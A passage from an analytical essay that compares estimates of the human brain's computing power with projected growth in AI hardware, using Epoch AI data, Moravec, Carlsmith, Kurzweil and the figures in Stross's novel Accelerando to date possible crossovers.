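The visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see, offers a way to test the scaling. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec says it has ten billion neurons, which continually judge the possible orientations and colours at every point in the image. He says that efficient programs need over 100 calculations for each judgement. If each neuron performs the equivalent of 1,000 instructions a second, as his brain estimate implies, the visual cortex should perform the equivalent of 10^13 instructions a second,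 enough for 10,000 judgements at each of a million points, ten times a second. Orientations and colours alone would hardly need that many, although the visual cortex also processes depth, movement and shape.

Image-recognition networks give a lower estimate. Carlsmith notes that the network ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 operations to classify one image, or 10^11 operations per second at ten images a second. Moravec puts a tenth of the brain's neurons in the visual cortex, so the whole brain would need 10^12 operations per second, a hundredth of his estimate. But naming the main object in a photograph is only part of what the visual cortex does. If it is a hundredth of the total, the estimate rises back to 10^14.

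Nobody knows the right fraction, which is part of why Carlsmith gives functional estimates less weight. He also doubts that programmers know how much computation it takes to reproduce everything the retina does, because some recent neural networks that predict how retinal cells respond need far more computation than Moravec's edge detectors. He takes the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 is not much too low.

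### Imitating a brain and simulating one

Moravec's estimate of 1,000 instructions a second per neuron is for very efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons, at about 1 MIPS per group. An edge detector, for instance, has to find the same edges as the retina, but it doesn't need parts that resemble retinal cells. Moravec acknowledged that this rate would probably be too low to simulate individual neurons, since a neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second, which leaves only one instruction per pulse.

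This is a good defence if the question is when machines could do the work people do. It also explains why the emulation figures are not corrections to Moravec's. Copying a particular person's brain may require reproducing details that a machine doing the same job can ignore. But the defence assumes that efficient programs exist for the functions nobody has yet programmed, and the retina provides no direct evidence about those.

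A brain's rating depends on whether it is imitating a computer or a computer is imitating it, so the estimate doesn't measure how much computation the tissue does in any absolute sense. Moravec (1998), *Power and Presence*, puts people's general-purpose calculating ability at less than a millionth of a MIPS, because that is roughly how slowly they work when they imitate a computer by hand. A computer needs 100 million MIPS to imitate a brain, so the two ratings differ by at least 14 orders of magnitude. Deep Blue's rating varies less, from 3 million MIPS at chess to only about 1,000 at anything else.

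Simulating the parts more faithfully doesn't remove the difficulty. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network, which Carlsmith calculates would take about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run. For 10^11 neurons, that would come to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his central figure for the brain. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough.

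That result could mean a single neuron does far more than most models allow. But Beniaguev and colleagues also thought a smaller network might be enough, and the network had to predict precise voltages and spike times that may not matter to the brain. Carlsmith draws an analogy with a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't be used to do a supercomputer's work. He suggests a better test, which Beniaguev and colleagues proposed themselves: trying to teach a real neuron a task that normally takes a network of that size, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher estimates.

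### Scaling by mass

Even if the retina were typical of the human brain, a figure per gram would be reliable only if grams of brain were alike, and the number of neurons in a gram varies greatly between regions. The human cerebellum holds about 80% of the brain's neurons in about 10% of its mass, while the cerebral cortex, with the white matter beneath it, holds less than 20% of the neurons in about 80% of the mass. The cerebellum therefore has more than thirty times as many neurons per gram. A forecaster who scaled up by mass from the cerebellum would get a very different estimate for the whole brain from one who scaled up from the cortex.

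The number of neurons per gram of brain also varies widely between species. A capybara and a rhesus macaque both have brains of around 80 grams, but the macaque has about four times as many neurons. Parrots and crows typically have about twice as many neurons as monkeys with brains of the same weight. Moravec's extrapolation from a gram of rat brain to a whole human brain is less bad than these cases suggest, since rats have only about twice as many neurons per gram as people do.

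An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's. At 50,000 MIPS per gram, matching it would take about 230 million MIPS, compared with 75 million for a human brain. Counting neurons instead of grams gives the same ranking, because the elephant also has about three times as many neurons. But nearly all of them are in its cerebellum, and its cortex has only about a third as many as a human's. If the cortex matters most for the abilities a forecaster cares about, both measures wrongly rank the elephant above the human.

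Counting spikes through synapses, as Carlsmith does, is better because it tracks something the brain uses to process information. It also avoids extrapolating from a small piece of tissue to the whole brain. The forecaster then needs mass only at the end, to divide the total by 1,500 grams, and any error in that mass is small compared with the uncertainty in the total.

### Parity with a rack

The GB200 rack's device density of 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per gram falls within the range of brain estimates. If one dense 16-bit operation counts as one instruction, the rack does about twice as much per gram as Moravec's brain estimate and about a fifth as much as Carlsmith's central one. Across Carlsmith's full range, the rack is anywhere from 20 times denser than the brain to 500 times less dense. It is about 5,000 times less dense than the least demanding of the three emulations. Machines may therefore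 have already reached parity per gram, but only if the standard is matching the brain's function rather than emulating it.

A computer can match a brain's total computation without matching its computation per gram, because it can weigh more than a brain. The whole rack does 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 180 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and above the top of his plausible range. But it weighs as much as 900 brains, so it does less computation per gram than a brain does at that central estimate. One of its GPUs does 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is also more than the central estimate for a whole brain.

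The comparison also depends on how much supporting mass is counted. A brain needs a body to feed and cool it, just as a rack needs power and cooling. With a 70-kilogram body included, Carlsmith's central estimate comes to 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP/s per gram. The rack alone does a fifth as much per gram as the brain alone, but with everything it needs to run in orbit it does 2 to 4 × 10^10, slightly more than the brain and body together.

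A machine at parity with a brain does not necessarily do what a brain does. The rack's figure is a peak speed, and Carlsmith warns that a real machine would also need enough memory, enough bandwidth to move data where it is needed, and suitable software.

Every estimate in the table puts brain tissue thousands of times above 1 MIPS per gram, but Stross's forecast averages over the planets, so it depends on the total computation per brain. Carlsmith's plausible range for that total spans a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If chip output doubled every two years, the two ends of his range would put the crossover about 27 years apart.

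## Projecting hardware growth

The growth rate affects the date of a crossover as much as the brain estimate does. The two ends of Carlsmith's range give crossover dates 27 years apart if computing power doubles every two years, but ten years apart if it doubles every nine months. Researchers have published both doubling times for AI hardware, and both are right, because the two-year figure describes chips and the nine-month figure describes whole supercomputers.

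### Which series to extend

System-wide density rises in proportion to installed compute, so forecasting when it will reach 1 MIPS per gram requires a projection of installed compute. Good records of installed compute go back only a few years. Moravec and Kurzweil instead used speed per dollar, for which records go back much further. Moravec's graph covers 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, starting with mechanical calculators. But to calculate total installed compute from speed per dollar, a forecaster also needs to know how much people will spend on computers.

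Records of speed per gram are scarce, but speed per watt is a fair substitute.

Most of the recent figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Its researcher Robi Rahman measured the speed of individual chips in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* and their speed per watt in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 whole machines and fitted trends to those that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating.

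| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip, 16-bit (Rahman) | 36% | 2.3 years | 22 years |
| Speed per watt, leading chips (Rahman) | 40% | 2 years | 21 years |
| Speed per dollar, AI chips sold 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 150% | 9 months | 7.5 years |
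| AI computing capacity added each quarter, since 2024 (Epoch AI) | 150% | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Installed AI compute, 2025 (Epoch AI) | 200% | 7.6 months | 6 years |

The first three rows measure how much better the chips get. The last three also include growth in the number of chips people buy, which is why they show much faster growth.

Estimates of the growth rate can differ even for a single series. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) estimated that speed per dollar grew around 30% a year, at which a thousandfold gain takes 26 years. At Epoch's newer estimate of 49%, it takes 17 years, but that figure is an average over uneven progress. Epoch found that speed per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

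The fifth row describes new capacity, not total capacity. Quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year in 2023, but their growth has since slowed to 2.5-fold a year. Growth in total capacity lags behind such changes. The total tripled in 2025, and if additions grow 2.5-fold again in 2026, the total will grow about 2.7-fold, ignoring retired chips.

Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips in late 2025 were equivalent to roughly 15 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the total was about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, a tenth of the deliberately generous figure used earlier for all machines on Earth. Growth of 2.7-fold would bring it to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s by the end of 2026.

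### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil claims that computing power grows faster than exponentially. He argues that each generation of technology provides better tools for designing the next, so the doubling time shrinks. He calls this the law of accelerating returns.

Moravec's graph seems to support him. The computation a given sum of money could buy rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two years. Moravec put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

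Nagy and colleagues (2011) ran statistical tests on six long records of how well machines store, transmit and process information, and rejected a constant growth rate in all six. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite that result and a similar one by the economist William Nordhaus. They conclude that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less.

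But rejecting a constant rate doesn't establish that the rate keeps rising. Slow growth in the mechanical era followed by faster, steady growth in the electronic era would also fail the test, and recent figures fit this pattern better. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's GB300 does about 37 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, which came out in 2016. Over nine years, that is a doubling every 1.7 years. Moravec's 12-month doubling would have produced a 500-fold gain, and a shrinking doubling time would have produced even more.

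### The end of Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, smaller transistors made chips faster without making them hotter. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to the product of its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), the square of its voltage, and the number of switches per second.

Suppose an engineer shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lowers the voltage in proportion. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its former value, the square of the voltage falls to 0.49, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Power is proportional to the product of these three, so each transistor uses about half as much. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so the heat per square centimetre stays the same. A chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times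 as fast, and do nearly three times as much work.

This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers couldn't keep lowering the voltage. At very low voltages a transistor never fully switches off, so it leaks current even when idle. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink leaves the power per transistor unchanged and doubles the heat per square centimetre. Manufacturers reduced that increase to 1.4-fold per shrink by holding clock speeds at a few gigahertz, and used the extra transistors to do more operations at once. AI benefited more than most software because it consists largely of multiplications that can run in parallel.

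Two of Nvidia's chips, the V100 of 2017 and the H100 of 2022, show the effect on heat per gram. Each has about 8 square centimetres of silicon, weighing roughly 1.4 grams. The V100 draws 300 watts and the H100 draws 700, so heat per gram of silicon rose from about 210 watts to about 490. Speed at 16 bits rose about eightfold, the product of a 3.4-fold gain in efficiency and a 2.3-fold increase in power.

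A forecast based on speed per gram of silicon would count the full eightfold gain. But the H100 also needs 2.3 times as much power and cooling equipment, so the gain for a self-sufficient machine, such as a satellite, is closer to 3.4-fold.

### Growth bought with money and power

Pilz and colleagues break down the 2.5-fold annual growth of leading supercomputers in three ways. The number of chips per machine rose 1.6-fold a year, and so did the speed of each chip. Chips in general improved more slowly, probably because the leading machines use the best ones. Power use doubled each year, while speed per watt rose only 1.34-fold. Hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year, so speed per dollar rose about 1.3-fold. The factors don't multiply exactly to 2.5 because each comes from a separate fit.

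Speed that grows 2.5-fold a year increases about 240-fold in six years. Higher spending accounts for a factor of 47 and more speed per dollar for only about 5, so a buyer with a fixed budget would have got a machine about five times as fast.

Growth from better hardware and growth from higher spending need separate projections. Improvements in chip design and manufacturing can keep multiplying the computation a fixed budget buys for as long as physics and engineering allow. Spending can grow quickly only while it is small compared with the money available. A company that spends 1% of its revenue on computers can double its spending several times, but once it spends 60%, it can't double again without borrowing or finding new investors.

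Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030. The leading supercomputer would then reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s with two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They considered the chips and the money attainable but expected power to be the main obstacle, which might push companies to spread training across several sites.

After ten more years of the same growth, one machine would cost about $120 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. It would draw 9,000 gigawatts, about two and a half times the world's present electricity consumption. Growth therefore has to slow before 2040, even if chips improve on schedule. If spending then levelled off, performance would grow 1.3-fold a year through better performance per dollar, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every nine months.

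There is little sign of a break in the trend yet. Pilz and colleagues projected a machine equal to 500,000 H100s for June 2026. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Prometheus data centre had reached about 760,000 by the end of May, although the two groups may define the unit slightly differently. Since August 2024 the record computing speed for a single site has doubled every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months. Together these rates imply that speed per watt rose about 1.4-fold a year, so the recent acceleration comes mostly from building bigger sites.

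Hardware growth depends on money and supply chains as much as on chip design. Headlines in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. They also report that AI chip production in 2025 was limited by memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, rather than by the processors themselves.

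The fitted rate also depends on which machines are included. Summit, the leading machine of 2019, was unusually fast for its time. From Summit to xAI's Colossus in March 2025, the record rose 57-fold, or only 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold a year for the top ten. A forecaster who used only the record holders would have projected much slower growth when growth was in fact speeding up.

### How far wrong a projection can go

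Farmer and Lafond tested the reliability of such projections on historical cost data for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. At each point in a technology's record, they estimated the trend from the five most recent annual changes and extended it by up to 20 years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

In one forecasting model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so a setback this year raises expected costs in every later year. If a forecaster has m years of data and looks h years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to h + h²/m. The h term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the h²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, which adds to the error in each year of the forecast.

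Transistor prices are the record closest to computing speed. Over 38 years they fell by an average of 0.50 a year on a natural logarithmic scale, or about 39%, and the shocks had a standard deviation of 0.24. Twenty more years at that rate would make transistors 22,000 times cheaper. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in successive years tend to go in the same direction, which widens the forecast error. With this effect included, the 95% interval is a factor of about 35 in either direction, or a fall of between 630-fold and 770,000-fold. The factor is about 10 for a ten-year forecast and about 4 for a five-year forecast.

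By the same calculation, a forecaster who expects the 22,000-fold fall in 20 years should allow for it to take anywhere from 14 to 29 years.

That example is favourable because it has nearly four decades of data. With five years of data and shocks of the same size, the expected squared error of a 20-year forecast would be about three times as large. Records of installed AI compute cover only about five years. Installed compute also depends on companies' budgets, which Farmer and Lafond's model of costs doesn't cover.

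The method is also somewhat biased towards optimism. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over their full records, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known to exclude them. Even for the technologies they kept, there is evidence that progress was slightly slower than predicted when forecasts looked more than 11 years ahead.

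Some forecasters prefer Wright's law, which links cost to the total number of units made so far instead of to the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found it only slightly more accurate than date-based forecasting, although it seems better suited to a boom in spending. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

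### Moravec's prediction and its outcome

In 1998 Moravec predicted that home computers would reach his estimate of human brainpower, 100 million MIPS, before 2030. He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. In a 2009 passage quoted by Grace (2015), he wrote that reductions in cost and size had slowed since 1990, that a home computer had about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. That implies a doubling every 18 to 27 months, compared with the 12 months he had reported in 1998. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown, and her estimate of 2015 prices was within a factor of three of his original curve.

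Recent prices favour the original prediction. According to Epoch AI, the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025 provided 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, a measure that multiplies each operation by the number of bits it handles. Dividing by 16 gives about 9 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second for $1,000. If one such operation counts as one instruction, that is 90 million MIPS, close to Moravec's target. The true figure is somewhat lower because some chips are rated on 4-bit arithmetic, but $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 in today's money, which more than offsets the difference.

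This scoring still favours the prediction, because the price covers only the chip and not the rest of the computer, and nobody can buy a small fraction of a data-centre chip. Measured in ordinary instructions instead, a home computer with 16 processor cores does 160,000 MIPS, less than 0.2% of the target, even if each core executes a generous ten billion instructions a second.

Memory has fallen much further behind. An H100 does about a billion MIPS, so by Moravec's ratio of one megabyte per MIPS, it should have about a billion megabytes of memory. It has 80,000, about 12,000 times less.

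The result also depends on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, enough chips to match one brain would cost about $11,000. Moravec was therefore roughly right about the price of arithmetic, which he predicted by extending a curve. The humanlike robots he expected to follow also need suitable software.

### Whether the curve can be trusted to continue

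Nordmann objects to this whole way of forecasting. He wrote in 2008 that chipmakers have never denied that Moore's Law will meet physical limits, but believers in the singularity extend it indefinitely. They also apply it to biotechnology, nanotechnology and the study of the mind, where nothing guarantees the same growth. One of his examples is communication between brains and computers, which rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006. Extending that trend to the speed of speech ignores the intense concentration each bit required of the user.

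He adds that Moore's Law lasted partly because the industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. Such a trend can end when the plan becomes too expensive, even if physics would allow it to continue.

Kurzweil answers that each technology reaches its limits, but another replaces it. Computing has moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and speed per dollar kept rising throughout. Moravec gives an example from integrated circuits. In the mid-1970s, engineers warned that chips were near their limits because their features were nearly as small as the wavelength of the light used to make them, and because they would soon produce too much heat to remove. The industry switched to shorter wavelengths, lowered voltages and found better materials, and progress sped up.

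The record since then partly supports both sides. In 1996, articles again predicted that progress might end within a decade. Moravec replied that quantum interference devices, which exploit the wave-like behaviour of electrons, were ready to take over and would probably appear in chips within about ten years. They didn't, and lowering the voltage, one of the remedies he had praised, stopped working in the mid-2000s. Yet speed per dollar kept rising, because parallel chips designed for video games turned out to suit AI and became the successor instead of quantum interference devices.

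A few past cases of one technology replacing another are reasonable evidence that it will happen again, but not that it will happen on time. A ten-year gap between technologies would barely show on a graph covering a century, but it would move a forecast date by ten years. Kurzweil's answer also applies only to computation per dollar. Most of the growth in leading supercomputers since 2019 came from higher spending, and no new technology takes over to continue that kind of growth when budgets run out.

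## Dating the crossover from brains to machines, and the threshold after it

A forecaster with a growth rate and an estimate of a brain's computing power can date the crossover by counting babies and chips. Stross did this twice in *Accelerando*, in bulletins set about three years apart. If his figures are taken literally, brains in the later bulletin are about twenty million times as powerful as those in the earlier one.

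### The novel's arithmetic

In the earlier bulletin, in the first chapter, 50,000 babies are born and 250,000 motherboards are made each day. Stross rates each board at just over 10^16 FLOP/s, about a tenth of his lower bound for a human brain, which implies at least 10^17 FLOP/s per brain. The day's babies add 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s and the day's boards add 2.5 × 10^21, so machines need one doubling to catch up. Stross expects them to take the lead in fourteen months, which matches the doubling time for microprocessors per person in his third chapter. The weak input is the number of births, which is about a seventh of the real figure.

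The later bulletin's figures don't make sense. It gives 10^23 MIPS as the total for both 45,000 babies and thirty million microprocessors, or about 2 × 10^24 instructions per second for each baby and 3 × 10^21 for each microprocessor. Hardware would have had to become roughly 300,000 times faster in three years, doubling every two months, and babies' computing power should not have changed in that time.

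The most likely explanation is that the 10^23 figure was in instructions per second and "MIPS" is a mistake, though nothing in the novel confirms this. But dividing everything by a million gives 2 × 10^18 instructions per second for a baby, which is consistent with the earlier lower bound, and 3 × 10^15 for a microprocessor, which is a third of the speed of a motherboard in the first chapter and close to that of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips today.

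It also seems odd that the two totals are equal when the crossover is still ten months away, but rounding can explain this. If machine output doubles every fourteen months, it grows 1.6-fold in ten months. Machines that now add 60% as much as babies do would therefore catch up on schedule, and today's totals would both round to 10^23.

Even with the unit corrected, the schedule is inconsistent. The crossover is fourteen months away in the first chapter and still ten months away three years later. Stross's date slipped by more than two and a half years because he raised his estimate for a brain about twentyfold. At the higher estimate of 2 × 10^18 per baby, the motherboards in the first chapter were between five and six doublings behind instead of one.

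### Births against chips

The United Nations puts births at about 132 million a year, or 360,000 a day. For the machines, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the five largest designers have delivered, and converts them into H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the H100's marketed rating, which works out at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice the 16-bit speed used here.

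Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 12 million H100 equivalents by mid-2025 and 20 million by the end of that year. Epoch AI reports that the total grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which brings it to about 31 million, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Buyers therefore received about 11 million in the first half of 2026, or 60,000 a day, adding 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s daily.

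The daily figure is rough because it is the difference between two rounded totals. Epoch's estimates for individual chips are also typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An error of that size moves the crossover by a little over half a doubling time, which is small compared with the effect of the brain estimate.

| Operations per second per brain | Added by a day's births | Doublings until chips match | Date if output doubles every 9 months | Date if output doubles every 2 years |
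|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 3.6 × 10^19 | Already ahead | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith, central) | 3.6 × 10^20 | 2.6 | Early 2028 | Mid-2031 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 3.6 × 10^21 | 5.9 | Late 2030 | Early 2038 |
| 10^17 (Carlsmith, high end) | 3.6 × 10^22 | 9.2 | Early 2033 | Late 2044 |

If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computation is right, the crossover has already happened, but machines are still 36 doublings behind the most demanding emulation estimate, 10^25. A forecaster can therefore get almost any date from last year to the end of the century by changing only the brain estimate and keeping the same facts about chips.

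The dates in the nine-month column also become less believable further down the table. Spending by the largest cloud companies is growing about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI, and speed per dollar has been growing about 49%. Together these produce the 2.5-fold annual growth (1.7 × 1.49) behind a nine-month doubling. On the highest estimate in the table, reaching the crossover in 2033 would require a 600-fold increase in output. Seven years of better chips would supply a factor of about 16, so spending would have to rise nearly 40-fold. Spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, and 40 times that is a third of world GDP. According to Epoch's essay, rapid growth in spending may not last beyond 2026.

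A crossover in daily additions also comes well before machines overtake all living people in total computation. The 8.2 billion people alive equal about 60 years of births. At 10^15 operations per second each, their brains total 8 × 10^24, about 270 times the installed compute of AI chips. Machines would need another eight doublings to match that.

### How much computing the world had in 2007

Epoch's count covers only dedicated AI chips and starts in 2022. Hilbert and López (2011) made a much broader count in *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, tracking 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007. They found that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007. That capacity had grown 58% a year, doubling every 18 months.

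Taking 10^17 as the maximum number of nerve impulses in a brain each second, Hilbert and López equate the computers of 2007 with 64 people, and those of 1999 with one. A passage from the paper that Mother Jones (2011) reprinted puts the 2007 total "in the same ballpark area" as a single brain, although it is 64 times as large by that estimate. The 10^17 figure is at the top of Carlsmith's range. On his central estimate, the 2007 total matches 6,400 brains.

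A growth rate of 58% implies that computers added about 6 × 10^15 instructions per second each day in 2007, or six brains' worth on that central estimate. In the first half of 2026, AI chips added 60,000 brains' worth a day. If an instruction is treated as equal to a 16-bit operation, the daily addition grew 10,000-fold in about 19 years, doubling every 17 months. The nine-month doubling since 2024 is nearly twice as fast.

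If the combined capacity of general-purpose computers had kept growing 58% a year since 2007, it would now be about 4 × 10^22 instructions per second, slightly more than that of all AI chips. Even if this extrapolation is right, adding ordinary computers to the installed total reduces the number of doublings still needed by only about one.

### Lifetimes, idle time and learning

A brain does more computation over its lifetime than a chip of the same speed because it lasts longer. A brain runs day and night for about 70 years, while AI chips last several years, though Epoch AI notes that the exact figure is controversial. If a chip lasts five years, the brain does about 14 times as many operations. Machines would then overtake babies in lifetime operations almost four doublings after overtaking them in speed.

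Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, but this hardly matters for now. When the total triples every year, chips more than five years old account for less than 1% of it. Retirement would matter a great deal if sales levelled off. With five-year lifetimes, installed compute would settle at five years' worth of sales and could then grow only as fast as the chips improved.

Chips can also be idle, or not yet plugged in. Of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Hilbert and López's total also includes idle capacity. López and Hilbert (2012) explain in *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity* that they measured communication by what people actually sent, but computing by the maximum that the installed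 machines could do.

Stross's first-chapter bulletin is about "conscious processing power", but many running chips do nothing he would recognise as thinking. In its essay, Epoch tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, including OpenAI and Anthropic, used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta use much of their computing power to rank advertisements and posts. The same objection applies to brains, since a good part of every brain controls balance, breathing and digestion.

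Learning is harder to put on a common scale. A brain learns while it works, but a chip that runs a finished AI model usually leaves the model unchanged, and developers improve it in separate training runs on other chips. A machine total that includes both kinds of work therefore counts learning as extra computation, which a brain total does not.

Other differences favour the machines. A newborn's brain weighs about a quarter of an adult's, and a person needs some twenty years to become a skilled worker, whereas an operator can load a trained model onto a new chip in minutes. Deaths also offset nearly half of births, so counting only the net increase in brains would bring the crossover forward by about one doubling. Each of these corrections is smaller than the range of brain estimates, but together they can easily move the date by several years.

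The choice of workload also changes the growth rate. Epoch has an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when running AI agents, which work through long tasks and keep a lot of text in memory. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Switching to the index would shorten the doubling time from about nine months to five and a half. The faster rate probably won't last. A Russian news report on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), explains that moving from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 multiplied each chip's capacity by eight, while the next step, to Rubin, multiplies it by only about 2.2. It also reports that in a check with one model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the speed that the index predicts.

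### From the crossover to one MIPS per gram

The planets have a measured mass of about 2.7 × 10^30 grams, a third more than in Stross's bulletin. At 1 MIPS per gram, they would provide 2.7 × 10^36 instructions per second. The corrected mass adds less than half a doubling.

In the novel, factories make 10^23 MIPS a day when the ten-year countdown begins. A year's output is then 3.7 × 10^31 instructions per second, which is 16 doublings short of the threshold. Reaching it in ten years requires a doubling time of about seven months. If the 10^23 figure was actually in instructions per second rather than MIPS, the yearly output is a million times smaller, the gap is 36 doublings, and the doubling time has to be about three months.

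Neither unit makes the whole paragraph plausible. With MIPS, the ten-year forecast requires fast but imaginable growth, but the figure for the babies is absurd. With plain instructions per second, that figure makes sense, but the forecast requires growth that no computing industry has ever sustained. Stross's own trend favours the slower pace. If the number of microprocessors doubles every fourteen months and the speed of each one doubles every two years, total output doubles about every nine months, and 36 doublings take 26 years.

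From today's installed compute of about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, the threshold is 46 doublings away. Reaching it would take 35 years, until 2061, if compute doubles every nine months, and 93 years, until 2119, if it doubles every two years. Over so many doublings, small revisions to the growth rate shift the date by years. An earlier estimate for Epoch, Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Using its seven-month doubling time instead of nine months moves the threshold from 2061 to 2053.

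Those dates assume that growth carries on regardless of what it costs or how much power it uses. They also assume that 1 MIPS per gram is the right level to wait for, and changing the level moves the date just as easily:

| Level of installed compute | Doublings from mid-2026 | Date at 9 months per doubling | Date at 2 years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living human brains, at 10^15 each | 8 | 2032 | 2042 |
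| 0.001 MIPS per gram of planet | 36 | 2053 | 2099 |
| 1 MIPS per gram of planet | 46 | 2061 | 2119 |
| 1 MIPS per gram of planets and Sun | 56 | 2068 | 2138 |
| 1,000 MIPS per gram of planet | 56 | 2068 | 2139 |

A thousandfold change in the threshold is about ten doublings, so it shifts the date by seven and a half years at the faster rate and by twenty at the slower one. Including the Sun has nearly the same effect as a thousandfold increase in the threshold, because the Sun weighs about 750 times as much as all the planets together. Stross's bulletin gives the mass of the planets but refers to the processing power of the solar system "per gram of matter", so a reader could fairly include the Sun.

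The doubling that crosses 1 MIPS per gram looks the same on the growth curve as the ones before and after it. The date of Stross's threshold also depends on his choice of the gram, whereas the date of a real change in the world wouldn't depend on the unit of measurement. A threshold of 1 MIPS per ounce would have arrived nearly five doublings sooner, and 1 MIPS per kilogram ten doublings sooner.

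The first row doesn't depend on units and lies 38 doublings before Stross's threshold. On Carlsmith's central estimate, machines at 1 MIPS per gram would do about 330 billion times as much computing as all of humanity. If the hardware does bring on a drastic change, it is hard to see why it would come so late.

### How Kurzweil reached 2045

Kurzweil's best-known date comes from a similar calculation. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he multiplied 10^16 operations per second per brain by ten billion people to get 10^26 for all human brains. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computers, each year's new machines would do 10^35 operations per second, a billion times as many as all human brains. He judged this change profound and disruptive enough to call the singularity, and set the date at 2045.

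A total of 10^35 operations per second, averaged over the mass of the planets, is about 0.04 MIPS per gram. Kurzweil's level is thus within five doublings of Stross's, although Kurzweil bases his on the number of brains rather than on mass.

Kurzweil's spending assumption has held up surprisingly well, since investment in AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. But the price of computation has recently been falling too slowly to meet his 2045 date. The average AI chip sold at the end of 2025 did about 9 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000. Reaching 10^26 by 2045 would take a further trillionfold gain, or 40 doublings, which means one every six months. At the recent rate of one every 1.7 years, $1,000 would not buy that much until the 2090s. His date therefore depends on doubling times continuing to shrink, as he expects.

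Higher spending could partly make up for prices falling more slowly than expected. Total output of AI chips is now doubling about every nine months, partly because spending is growing. If that continued, the machines built in a single year would match his figure for all human brains in about 2035, close to the early 2030s he predicted. Annual output would reach a billion times that figure in the late 2050s, if the world could pay for it.

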